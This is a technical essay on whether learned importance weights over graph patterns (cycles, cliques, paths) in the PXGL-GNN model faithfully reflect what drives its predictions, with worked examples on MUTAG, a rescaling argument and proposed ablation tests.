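# Testing whether importance weights over graph patterns are faithful to the model

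## Graph models, patterns and the meaning of faithfulness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In chemistry, each node is an atom and each edge a bond, and the network predicts some property of the molecule. Researchers also use GNNs on biological networks and in criminal justice. It is hard to trace a GNN's predictions to reasons a person would recognise, so researchers have proposed many ways to explain them. Some of these explanations assign weights to patterns. A pattern is a family of subgraphs with a common shape, such as paths, cycles (rings) or cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to each other).

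Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis*, trained a network of this kind to classify molecules by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. It learns one weight for each of seven patterns, and the weights add up to 1. After training, the weight on cycles, or rings, was 0.654, which Wang and colleagues treat as the contribution of rings. The network may well rely on rings, but 0.654 is a parameter inside the model, and how much the prediction would change if the rings were different has to be measured separately.

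### From atoms to a prediction

In a graph with node features, every node has a list of numbers. For a molecule, the list can encode each atom's element. With three elements, carbon might be (1, 0, 0), nitrogen (0, 1, 0) and oxygen (0, 0, 1).

A GNN revises these lists in rounds of message passing. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, break each round into three operations. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbours, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node's list by combining the aggregate with its previous list. In the three-atom chain carbon–nitrogen–oxygen, under the simplest possible rules, each atom receives its neighbours' lists as messages, sums them, and adds the sum to its own list.

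| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

After one round, the carbon's list includes information from the nitrogen but none from the oxygen, which is two bonds away. The oxygen's information reaches the carbon in the second round. A real network also multiplies the lists by learned matrices and passes them through a non-linear function, but information still travels one bond per round.

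Pooling then combines the nodes' lists into a single list for the whole graph, called the graph's representation. Averaging over the nodes is a common choice, and gives (0.67, 1, 0.67) after one round in the example. To classify the graph, a final layer turns this representation into a probability for each class.

An ordinary GNN has no step that detects rings. A ring affects the prediction only by changing the nodes' lists of numbers, and pooling then mixes those changes with the effects of everything else in the graph. Wang and colleagues instead build the patterns into the model. For each pattern, they sample ten subgraphs from every graph, compute a representation from those samples and multiply it by the pattern's weight λ. They then add up the weighted representations.

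### The MUTAG dataset

The molecules in their example come from MUTAG, a small dataset often used in work on explaining GNNs. *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, a 1991 chemistry paper by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, collected published results for more than 200 compounds from the Ames test, which detects mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The paper fitted an equation to 188 of these compounds, which make up MUTAG. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, 125 have high mutagenic activity and 63 have little or none, so a classifier that always answers "mutagenic" is right about two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues' network reaches 94.87% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. They hold out a tenth of the data for testing, about 19 molecules, so a single molecule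 changes a run's accuracy by about five percentage points.

All 188 compounds that Debnath and colleagues chose are aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds. Each therefore has at least one flat, stable ring of the benzene type and a nitro group, a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens (NO2). Because every molecule has a ring, the presence of one cannot separate the two classes, which matters when interpreting a weight on rings.

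The number and arrangement of rings might matter. Debnath and colleagues found that compounds with three or more fused rings were much more potent than compounds with one or two. The main determinants in their equation, however, were hydrophobicity (how strongly the molecule prefers an oily solvent to water) and the energy of the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital (roughly, how readily the molecule takes up an electron). A network with a large weight on cycles could be responding to fused rings, using the ring system as a proxy for hydrophobicity, or responding to which elements are in the sampled rings. The figure of 0.654 is compatible with all three explanations.

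Papers use the name MUTAG for different datasets, so results under that label are not always comparable. *MAGE* (2024) uses "Mutag" for a collection of 4,337 molecules that other authors call Mutagenicity. The smallest molecular dataset in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark has 1,768 graphs, so their "MUTAG" cannot be the original set of 188 molecules either.

### What an explanation explains

Most explainers deal with one prediction at a time. GNNExplainer, an early and widely used example, searches for a small subgraph of the input that preserves the network's output for that input. Other methods try to characterise the whole model. XGNN generates new graphs that the network assigns to a given class, to try to show what the network responds to in general. Wang and colleagues propose also explaining the representation, that is, what information about a graph the pooled list contains.

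Pattern weights explain, at most, the model's representation. The whole dataset shares one set of weights, so cycles get a weight of 0.654 whether a molecule has one ring or five. The weight therefore cannot explain why the network classified a particular compound as mutagenic. Even weights that describe the representation accurately may not describe what drives predictions, because the final layer may not use everything in the pooled representation.

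Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explainer analyses a trained model to find out what its predictions depend on. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most GNN explainers are of this type. Because the explainer is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model works. Self-explaining GNNs are meant to avoid this problem. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual design. An extractor scores the nodes or edges of the input, typically between 0 and 1, and uses the scores to select a subgraph. A classifier then predicts from that subgraph alone.

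Such an explanation may be wrong even though the classifier receives only the selected subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the node features in this subgraph derive from those of the input but need not be identical to them. In the three-atom chain, for example, the nitrogen's list already includes the oxygen after one round of message passing. If the extractor then discards the oxygen but passes on the nitrogen with its updated list, information about the oxygen still reaches the classifier.

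The weights in Wang and colleagues' network take part in the computation, as they do in self-explaining designs, although the network has no extractor that picks out the relevant part of each molecule. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against accepting weights at face value on that basis. They argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs to be verified with the same tests as a post-hoc method. They write about language models, where many researchers had taken attention weights (learned multipliers on the words of a text) to be interpretable by design until later experiments cast doubt on this. Pattern weights are also learned multipliers, which makes this a close precedent.

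### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is also a standard source for the subject's central distinction, between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model uses to reach its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people because it fits what they expect. An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which an extra component, trained on reasons written by humans, writes out a reason for each decision. These reasons will read well, but nothing ensures that they match what the system used to make the decision.

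An experiment with molecules shows both kinds of mismatch at once. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, wrote down a rule for which molecules bind to a protein called ADRB2: the molecule must contain a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain that ends in a charged amine group (NH2+). They labelled 934 molecules as binders and 14,290 as non-binders by this rule and trained a graph network on about nine tenths of them. On the rest it was perfect, with an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.)

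The rule does not explain this network's predictions, although anyone asked to explain them would point to it. McCloskey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that gives every atom a share of the prediction, and the only part it highlighted consistently was the NH2+ group. The atom scores picked out the atoms named in the rule with an AUC of 0.11, where random scores would give 0.5. When they made a small edit to a binder so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the network's score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

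The full rule is therefore a plausible but unfaithful explanation of this network. "It looks for NH2+" is much closer to the truth, though implausible to anyone who knows how the labels arose. McCloskey and colleagues began by assuming that Integrated Gradients is faithful, which proves little by itself, so their argument depends on the edits they made to molecules. With a network trained on a different rule, they followed a misplaced attribution to a carbon–oxygen double bond. When they changed it to a single bond, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

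It is easy to make the same mistake with MUTAG. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, recommends checking whether explanations on MUTAG identify carbon rings and NO2 groups, since chemists know that these may lead to mutagenic effects. Agarwal and colleagues count carbon rings with NO2 or NH2 groups as the correct answer for their dataset of that name. Such checks measure agreement with chemistry, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network has learned that chemistry. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trained GNN may rest on "an entirely different rationale". The chemistry is also more complicated than these checks assume. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) cautions that not every fragment ranked highly on MUTAG causes toxicity, because ring systems and other surroundings can merely strengthen or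 weaken the effect of a reactive group. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

They add that nobody should expect a perfect faithfulness score, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

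The difference matters when explanations are used for debugging, scientific inference or audits. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of GNN on graphs in which a coloured node revealed the label. On test graphs without that node, accuracy was only 51 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Penalising the networks for sensitivity to irrelevant nodes raised accuracy to between 71 and 74%, though the results varied widely from run to run. Younesian and colleagues warn that correcting an explanation may not improve the model if the explanation was unfaithful to begin with. In scientific inference, a chemist who trusted the ADRB2 network's perfect score would wrongly conclude that it had learned a binding mechanism. For audits, Agarwal and colleagues generated data in which the label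 depended strongly on a protected attribute, a stand-in for something like gender or race. Most of the eight explainers they tested gave much the same explanation after the attribute was flipped, so an auditor relying on them could have approved a discriminatory model.

### Sufficient and necessary

"What the model uses" is still too vague to test. The usual way to make it precise is to split the input graph into the explanation subgraph, which the explanation marks as relevant, and its complement, which is everything else. The explanation subgraph is sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the prediction however the complement changes. It is necessary if changing it while keeping the complement fixed changes the prediction.

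A network might answer "mutagenic" whenever a molecule has a nitro group or an amine group. In a molecule with both, the nitro group is sufficient for that answer, because as long as it is present, changes elsewhere make no difference. It is not necessary, because the amine group would produce the same answer without it. If the network instead requires both a nitro group and a ring, then in a molecule with one of each, the nitro group is necessary, because removing it changes the answer. It is not sufficient, because removing the ring also changes the answer.

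Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) give a chemical example in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. A network classes a molecule as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. One explanation consists of the nitrobenzene plus some bonds from other rings. Tan and colleagues call it sufficient but not necessary, because the network gives the same answer from this subgraph alone, but the extra bonds don't contribute to that answer. Another explanation consists of just three bonds, whose removal breaks up the nitrobenzene. They call it necessary but not sufficient.

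Their verdict on the larger subgraph depends on what "altering" means. Deleting all of it also removes the nitrobenzene and changes the answer, so by that test the subgraph is necessary. It fails only under a stricter definition, such as the one Azzolin and colleagues give, in which every change to the explanation subgraph must affect the output. They call an explanation strictly faithful if it is necessary in this sense and also strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the complement affects the output. Practical metrics test only some of the possible changes, so two metrics that test different changes can give different results for the same explanation.

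The two requirements are also in tension. A larger explanation subgraph is more likely to be sufficient, and the whole input graph always is, so sufficiency alone is a poor target. But a larger subgraph is also likely to contain more parts that could change without affecting the prediction.

A weight of 0.654 on cycles does not establish that rings are either necessary or sufficient for the network's predictions on MUTAG. Testing necessity requires altering the rings, or switching off the part of the network that handles them, and recording what happens to the output, while testing sufficiency requires holding the rings fixed and varying the rest of the molecule. Neither test fully isolates the effect of the rings. In an aromatic nitro compound, for example, the nitro group is typically bonded to the ring, so an edit that breaks the ring open also changes the nitro group's surroundings, and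 either change could shift the prediction.

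## How importance weights over patterns are learned

The weight of 0.654 on cycles comes from a network that Wang and colleagues call PXGL-GNN (for pattern-based explainable graph learning). Training adjusts the network's seven pattern weights together with all its other parameters, solely to classify the graphs correctly. Training does not check whether each weight matches its pattern's effect on the predictions.

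### From sampled subgraphs to weights

PXGL-GNN uses seven families of subgraphs: cycles, cliques, paths, trees, stars, wheels and graphlets. A path is a chain of distinct nodes, a tree is any connected subgraph without a cycle, and a star is a central node with several others attached. A wheel is a cycle plus a central node connected to every node of the cycle, and a graphlet is any small connected subgraph, typically with two to five nodes. The families overlap, because a triangle is a cycle, a clique and a graphlet, and every path or star is also a tree.

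For each graph, the network computes a prediction in five steps:

1. It samples Q = 10 subgraphs from each family. A Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a quick check of whether two graphs could have the same structure, screens out duplicates.
2. Each family has its own GNN, with five layers, which turns every sampled subgraph into a list of numbers.
3. The network averages the lists within each family. The average, z(m), is the representation of pattern m.
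4. It multiplies each z(m) by the weight λ(m) and adds up the seven products: g = Σ λ(m) z(m).
5. A three-layer classifier turns g into a probability for each class.

Message passing in the second step stays inside the sampled subgraph. For a molecule in MUTAG, the GNN for cycles receives the atoms of a ring but not the nitro group attached to it. It can still detect fused rings, because they contain extra cycles. Naphthalene, for example, has a ten-atom cycle around the outside of its two fused six-atom rings. Any contribution from the cycle representation on MUTAG therefore comes from the sizes of the rings and the elements in them.

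To keep the weights non-negative and their sum at 1, Wang and colleagues suggest computing them with a softmax, λ(m) = exp(w(m)) / Σ exp(w(k)), where each w can be any number. The loss L is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Training lowers it by adjusting the w's, the seven GNNs and the classifier at the same time. Differentiating the loss gives

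∂L/∂w(m) = λ(m) ∇L · (z(m) − g),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to g. A pattern's weight rises when moving g towards that pattern's representation would lower the loss. Because of the factor λ(m), large weights also tend to change faster than small ones, so an early lead can grow. That may be part of the reason why one pattern ends up with 0.45 to 0.65 of the total on every dataset.

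A second version, PXGL-EGK, uses graph kernels instead of GNNs. A graph kernel scores how similar two graphs are. Each kernel counts how often every member of a family occurs in each graph, multiplies the matching counts and adds up the products. If one graph has two six-atom rings and one five-atom ring, and the other has a single six-atom ring, their similarity on cycles is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. PXGL-EGK takes a weighted sum of the kernels, with weights λ under the same constraints as before. When labels are available, it learns weights that make graphs of the same class more similar to each other than to graphs of other classes. The counts ignore node features, so they don't distinguish carbon from nitrogen. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for moving to GNNs.

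### The weights on eight datasets

Wang and colleagues trained PXGL-GNN, with and without class labels, on two datasets of molecules (MUTAG and NCI1), two of proteins (PROTEINS and DD), two of collaboration networks (COLLAB and IMDB-B) and two of Reddit discussion threads (REDDIT-B and REDDIT-M5K). The table shows the largest weight on each dataset, averaged over ten runs, with the reported standard deviation. If all patterns had equal weight, each weight would be 0.143.

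| Dataset | Top pattern | Weight with labels | Weight without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | cycles | 0.654 ± 0.085 | 0.546 ± 0.065 |
| NCI1 | cliques | 0.574 ± 0.075 | 0.482 ± 0.058 |
| PROTEINS | paths | 0.550 ± 0.070 | 0.463 ± 0.057 |
| DD | cliques | 0.572 ± 0.073 | 0.527 ± 0.063 |
| COLLAB | paths | 0.587 ± 0.065 | 0.478 ± 0.046 |
| IMDB-B | cliques | 0.453 ± 0.054 | 0.423 ± 0.051 |
| REDDIT-B | stars | 0.447 ± 0.006 | 0.455 ± 0.019 |
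| REDDIT-M5K | stars | 0.578 ± 0.033 | 0.585 ± 0.022 |

When there are no labels, the method instead computes a similarity for every pair of graphs from the distance between their representations, builds a target that exaggerates the strong similarities, and trains the network to match that target. This pulls the graphs into clusters.

The same pattern ranks first under both objectives on all eight datasets, and the same pattern ranks second on all but MUTAG and PROTEINS. This much agreement would be very unlikely if the top weight depended mainly on random starting values, so something about the data or the architecture evidently determines which pattern ranks first.

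The pattern with the largest weight may not be relevant to the label. The network trained without labels had no information about mutagenicity, so its weight of 0.546 on cycles cannot come from a link between rings and mutations. The pattern could still be relevant if the natural clusters in the data happened to match the classes, but on NCI1 they barely do. PXGL-GNN's clusters match the two classes with an accuracy of 56.4%, where guessing would give about 50% because the classes are almost equal in size. Cliques still have by far the largest weight on NCI1.

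Labels may have some effect, since the top weight is higher with labels on six of the eight datasets. But the choice of top pattern could depend entirely on what the two kinds of training share, including the graphs, the sampler and the seven GNNs. For instance, a family that supplies ten varied subgraphs per graph might get more weight than one that supplies a few similar ones, whatever the labels are.

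### The evidence for reading weights as importance

Wang and colleagues support this reading partly by plotting the results for PROTEINS with t-SNE, which places lists of numbers as points on a plane so that similar lists end up close together. They judge that the combined representation g does better than the three single-pattern representations plotted beside it. This is evidence that combining patterns helps, but it does not measure how much each pattern adds. The comparison also favours g, because the classifier learned from g and never from a single z(m).

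Wang and colleagues also report that PXGL-GNN is more accurate than nine other networks on every dataset. The margins are modest, with 94.87% against 93.24% for the next best network on MUTAG and 85.78% against 83.45% on NCI1. Accuracy shows that the representation is useful, but it would support the learned weights only if a network with different weights were less accurate. They did not train a network with all seven weights fixed at 0.143. Such a network might be just as accurate, since its GNNs could scale their outputs to compensate.

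The paper's two theorems do not show that the weights are faithful to the model either. One limits how much perturbing the graph can change g, and the other limits the gap between the loss on training graphs and on new ones. Both proofs rely only on the weights being non-negative and adding up to 1, so the theorems would also hold for random weights that meet these two conditions.

The figures reported for the ten runs are inconsistent, which weakens the spread as evidence that the weights are stable. On MUTAG, the standard deviation for cycles is 0.085, which is small compared with the gap between the weight on cycles and the weight on any other pattern. But the seven weights add up to 1 in every run, so the standard deviation for cycles can't exceed the sum of the other six, which is 0.046. With labels, the same problem occurs on seven of the eight datasets. The average weights for REDDIT-B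 without labels add up to 0.932 instead of 1. These may be reporting errors.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to domain knowledge, writing that a high weight on paths suits PROTEINS because paths reflect protein folding pathways. But a folding pathway is the series of shapes a protein passes through as it folds, while a path in a PROTEINS graph is a chain of neighbouring structural elements in the finished protein, so the match is at least partly just a similarity of names. Paths also have a weight of only 0.093 on DD, which is another dataset of proteins. Folding cannot explain both results, though the difference could come from how the two datasets represent proteins as graphs.

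Chemistry doesn't settle what weight cycles should get, either. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, counted it as a success when their explainer highlighted a carbon ring together with NH2 and NO2 groups. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, criticised an explanation from the same tool for including carbon rings, which occur in both classes and so are "not discriminative". Both papers used the larger collection of 4,337 molecules. The objection is stronger for the 188 molecules in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because all of them contain a ring. Their weight of 0.654 on cycles is consistent with the first account of the chemistry but hard to reconcile with the second.

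Stars on REDDIT-B are a better match. Ying and colleagues observed that question-and-answer threads typically have two or three users who each connect to many others, forming a star-like shape, while discussions look more like trees. But this observation describes the threads rather than the model, and PXGL-GNN gave stars much the same weight when it had no labels to predict.

Removing a pattern and measuring the effect would give more direct evidence than any of this, but Wang and colleagues never do so in the main paper or the appendices. The last appendix comes closest, comparing a version of PXGL-EGK that combines three kernels with each kernel alone. On MUTAG, the combination reaches a clustering accuracy of 76.1% (standard deviation 2.5 percentage points), and the random walk kernel alone reaches 74.3% (standard deviation 5.2). Because using one kernel alone means starting again without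 the other two, this comparison does not measure what a trained model loses when one pattern is removed. The appendix also does not compare the results with the learned weights.

### Cliques and wheels in molecules

It is unclear what the weights of some families could refer to. On NCI1, a collection of compounds screened for their ability to slow the growth of tumour cells, cliques have a weight of 0.574. Under the definition in Wang and colleagues' appendix, two nodes joined by an edge already form a clique. Nearly all the cliques in NCI1 must therefore be individual bonds, because a clique of three atoms is a three-membered ring, which few organic molecules contain, and four atoms all bonded to each other are far rarer.

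A pair of bonded atoms is a path, a tree and a graphlet as well as a clique. The first three families have weights of 0.022, 0.063 and 0.101 on NCI1, so the same two atoms can enter the network through four GNNs whose weights differ by a factor of up to 26. The clique family contains little besides these pairs, whereas the other families mix them with larger subgraphs. If the screen for duplicates takes the elements into account, the clique sample is roughly a list of which elements are bonded to which, such as carbon–carbon, carbon–nitrogen and carbon–oxygen. If it compares only shapes, all bonds count as duplicates and the sample shrinks to one or two subgraphs. Either way, the clique weight would not show that the network relies on tightly connected groups of atoms, although the word "clique" suggests this.

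A wheel in a molecule would need an atom bonded to every member of a ring around it, and hardly any organic molecule has one. With no samples to average, z(m) is undefined, and Wang and colleagues do not specify what the network uses in its place. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so even a family with no members gets a positive weight. Wheels have a weight of 0.026 on MUTAG and 0.012 on NCI1.

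Cliques are large and common in collaboration networks because everyone who worked on the same film or paper is connected to everyone else. This is a natural explanation for the cliques' weight of 0.453 on IMDB-B, but their weight is only 0.134 on COLLAB, which is also a collaboration dataset.

### Weights for subtree patterns

Learned pattern weights are older than PXGL-GNN. Nguyen, Nguyen and Mamitsuka (2021), in *Learning subtree pattern importance for Weisfeiler-Lehman based graph kernels*, gave a weight to every subtree pattern, meaning every kind of neighbourhood that a node can have out to a certain distance. To compare two graphs, their method finds the share of nodes in each graph that have a given pattern and takes the smaller share as the overlap. The distance between the graphs is a constant minus the weighted sum of the overlaps:

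d(G, G′) = b − (1/H) Σ w(v) · min(share of v in G, share of v in G′),

where H is the number of distances considered. Training penalises two graphs of the same class if they are more than 0.5 apart, and two graphs of different classes if they are less than 1.0 apart.

These weights do not have to add up to 1. Each starts at 1, which reproduces the ordinary unweighted kernel, and a constraint keeps them near 1. If each of the 500 training steps uses one pair of graphs and a step size of 0.0001, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, no weight can move by more than 0.05. The weights are therefore small corrections to a kernel that already works. They also multiply shares that stay fixed during training.

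Nguyen and colleagues ran two checks that the work on PXGL-GNN did not include. In artificial graphs, they planted a pattern that distinguished the two classes. Their method gave it a high weight, and accuracy rose from 82.4% with equal weights to 95% with learned weights. The same comparison on real data showed much smaller gains, from 86.95% to 88.37% on MUTAG and from 85.69% to 86.45% on NCI1. On these datasets, a model can classify almost as well without learning which patterns matter.

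### Masks fitted after training

GNNExplainer is designed to explain individual predictions, whereas λ applies to the whole dataset. It keeps the trained network's parameters fixed and multiplies every edge of one input graph by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, called a mask, to keep the probability of the predicted class high, the sum of the mask values small, and each value close to 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then removes the edges with low values, and the remaining edges form the explanation subgraph.

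Ying and colleagues derive the first aim from mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a prediction Y and a subgraph G_S, it equals H(Y) − H(Y | G_S), where H is entropy, or uncertainty. H(Y) is constant once the network is trained, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the network least uncertain about Y. Finding it exactly would require searching exponentially many subgraphs, so GNNExplainer uses fractional mask values instead. The derivation of this shortcut assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Ying and colleagues argue that the shortcut often gives good explanations in practice.

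An edge's mask value is not the same as its influence. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, when the contributions of a node's neighbours simply add up, the optimal subgraph contains exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. These are the edges that push the output towards the prediction. The optimal mask therefore leaves out an edge that pushes strongly in the other direction, even though that edge also affects the output.

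GNNExplainer has to fit a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, trains one small network to produce the masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network takes the trained GNN's representations of the two end nodes and returns a probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer samples subgraphs according to these probabilities and compares the GNN's prediction on each sample with its prediction on the whole graph. The network learns to select subgraphs that reproduce the GNN's own output, even when that output is wrong, whereas λ is trained to predict the correct label. After training, PGExplainer can explain new graphs without further fitting, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

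The nearest post-hoc counterpart to λ is *BrainNNExplainer* (2021), which fits a single mask for a whole dataset of brain networks while the predictor stays frozen. A shared mask makes sense for brain networks because they all have the same nodes, so an edge between two given brain regions means the same thing in each patient. Atoms in different molecules have no common numbering, so a weight shared across a dataset of molecules has to apply to something else, such as a pattern.

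### Extractors and attention

In self-explaining GNNs, the extractor learns together with the classifier. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) introduces one example, graph stochastic attention (GSAT). Its extractor gives each edge a probability, and the classifier receives a random sample of edges drawn with these probabilities. This randomness limits the information that reaches the classifier. Training rewards correct classification but penalises the extractor for reducing the randomness, so the extractor should reduce it only for edges that help to predict the label. This follows the information bottleneck principle, under which a model should pass on as little about the input as the task allows.

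A high GSAT score is therefore meant to indicate that an edge carries information about the label. That is closer to importance than anything in the training of λ, but a high score does not guarantee it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that GSAT can reach the lowest possible error with explanations that have nothing to do with the task.

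Graph attention places the weights inside message passing. In *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), a shared function scores each neighbour of a node, and a softmax turns the scores into coefficients that add up to 1 over the neighbourhood. The node then combines its neighbours' lists in those proportions. Like λ, the coefficients are positive and have a fixed total, and they come from ordinary training for the task.

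The fixed total makes the coefficients hard to compare across a graph. *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) includes each node in its own neighbourhood, so an atom with one neighbour divides the total between two nodes, and an atom with four neighbours divides it among five. If all nodes in a neighbourhood get equal attention, each coefficient is 0.5 for the first atom and 0.2 for the second, a difference that comes only from the number of neighbours.

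Each layer also has its own attention coefficients. To get one score per edge, Ying et al. and Luo et al. both average them over all layers when they compare attention with their own explainers. Ying et al. add that when a GNN classifies the nodes of a single large graph, an edge has the same attention values for every prediction, even if it is essential for classifying one node and irrelevant for another.

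## Why a pattern's weight can differ from its influence, and how to measure influence

In PXGL-GNN, a pattern affects the prediction only through the product λ(m)z(m), its weight times its representation. A small weight on a large representation can have the same effect as a large weight on a small one. The predictions therefore don't determine the weights, and Wang and colleagues could have obtained the same accuracy on MUTAG with very different weights.

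### Different weights, identical predictions

The derivation that follows is not in Wang and colleagues' paper or taken from another, but it uses only their formulas. Start with a trained network and its weights λ, and choose any other seven positive weights λ′ that add up to 1. Multiply each pattern's representation by λ(m)/λ′(m), and replace λ with λ′. The new graph representation is

Σ λ′(m) · [λ(m)/λ′(m)] z(m) = Σ λ(m) z(m) = g.

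Since g stays the same, the classifier returns the same probabilities for every graph, including graphs outside the training data. The loss and accuracy also stay the same.

The network can produce these rescaled representations by changing one matrix per branch (the GNN that handles one pattern). In the appendix, the last layer of a branch computes σ(UXW), where X contains the nodes' lists from the previous layer, U combines each node with its neighbours, W is a learned matrix and σ is the activation function. Averaging the result over nodes and samples gives z(m). If the layer is linear, or if σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then σ(cx) = cσ(x) for every positive number c. Multiplying W by c therefore multiplies z(m) by c. The same holds for a layer with a bias term if the bias is also multiplied by c. The argument would fail if σ levelled off for large inputs, as a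 sigmoid does. It would also fail if the network rescaled every z(m) to a fixed length before adding them up, but the formulas include no such step.

On MUTAG, the average weights are 0.654 for cycles and 0.095 for paths. These can be exchanged by multiplying the last matrix of the cycle branch by 0.654/0.095 (about 6.88) and that of the path branch by 0.095/0.654 (about 0.145), with the other five branches unchanged. The new network has a weight of 0.095 on cycles and 0.654 on paths, but it computes the same function and so classifies every molecule exactly as before. Anyone who took the weights as importance would conclude that the original relies mainly on rings and the new network mainly on chains of atoms.

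However, training is more likely to produce some of these equivalent networks than others. If all branches start with equal weights and outputs of similar size, a branch that helps lower the loss will tend to gain both a larger weight and a larger output, because the gradient acts on both factors of λ(m)z(m). A high final weight is then a sign that the branch was useful during training, which could explain why the same pattern repeatedly gets the highest weight.

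Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, also favours some solutions over others. Exchanging the two weights on MUTAG would multiply the penalty on the cycle branch's last matrix by about 47, so the copy would do worse than the original on the training objective. If the penalty applies only to the last matrix of each branch, it equals the sum of (s(m)/λ(m))², where the branch's scale s(m) is λ(m) times the size of that matrix. The scale must stay fixed to keep the predictions the same, and the penalty is then lowest when λ(m) is proportional to s(m)^(2/3). If the penalty applies to all five layers of a ReLU branch, and s(m) includes the sizes of all five matrices, the exponent drops to 2/7. A branch with ten times the scale of another would then get only about 1.9 times its weight.

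These tendencies can make λ reproducible and link it to the scale of each branch, but the link depends on the training set-up. Starting one branch with larger outputs, or changing the penalty, could change the weights while leaving the predictions much the same. Wang and colleagues do not report whether they used weight decay. Even a weight that tracked a branch's scale perfectly could be a poor measure of that branch's influence.

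### A small weight with a large effect

A simplified example network represents each pattern by a single number, called its score. The network multiplies each score by its pattern's weight, adds the products, and predicts class A if the total is above 0.75 and class B otherwise. It is given two graphs to classify, one from each class.

| Pattern | Weight | Score of the A graph | Score of the B graph | Mean score |
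|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paths | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stars | 0.1 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 1.5 | 0 | |

Both predictions are correct. Replacing the star scores with their mean changes the totals to 0.6 and 0.9, which flips both predictions. Replacing the path scores with their mean changes the totals to 1.65 and −0.15, which flips neither. Doing the same for cycles leaves the totals unchanged. Stars therefore have the most influence and cycles the least, the reverse of their order by weight.

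Part of the mismatch comes from the large star scores. Multiplying each weight by the average size of its scores corrects for this and gives 0.9 for stars, 0.6 for cycles and 0.15 for paths. Cycles still rank above paths, even though the cycle score is the same for both graphs and so can't help separate them. The same could happen on MUTAG, where every molecule has a ring. If the cycle branch produced nearly the same representation for every molecule, then even with a weight of 0.654 it would add nearly the same list of numbers to g each time.

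Multiplying each pattern's weight by how much its scores vary would rank the patterns correctly here, because this network only adds the weighted scores and compares the sum with a threshold. PXGL-GNN has a three-layer classifier after the sum, and that classifier may not use all the information in g. A branch's contribution could vary widely between molecules, for example with their size, without affecting the predicted class. To find out whether it does affect the class, one has to change the contribution and run the classifier again.

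### Four ways to remove a pattern

The simplest ablation sets a branch to zero, which replaces g with g − λ(m)z(m) and leaves the other weights unchanged. Rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 would be a mistake, because the test would no longer isolate the removed branch. On MUTAG, removing cycles and rescaling would multiply every other contribution by 2.89.

Zeroing a branch's output measures how much the model depends on that output, including any part that is the same for every graph. In the example, zeroing cycles lowers both totals by 0.6. This flips neither prediction, but it would flip the A graph's if the threshold were 1, which also separates the two original totals. That error would come from removing a constant offset that the classifier was trained with, not from losing information about the graph.

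Replacing the branch's output with its mean over many graphs avoids this problem. The new representation is g − λ(m)(z(m) − z̄(m)), where z̄(m) is the mean. This replacement keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what differs from graph to graph, so it tests whether the model uses the pattern to tell graphs apart. However, the mean of many ring representations may not resemble the representation of any real ring.

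Swapping in the value from another graph keeps each branch's output realistic. The tester repeats the swap with many donor graphs and averages the results. Donors from the other class show whether the pattern carries information the model uses to separate the classes, while donors from the same class show how sensitive the prediction is to other differences. The combination of branch outputs can still be impossible. For instance, the paths sampled from a molecule run through its ring, so a ring representation from a different molecule may contradict them.

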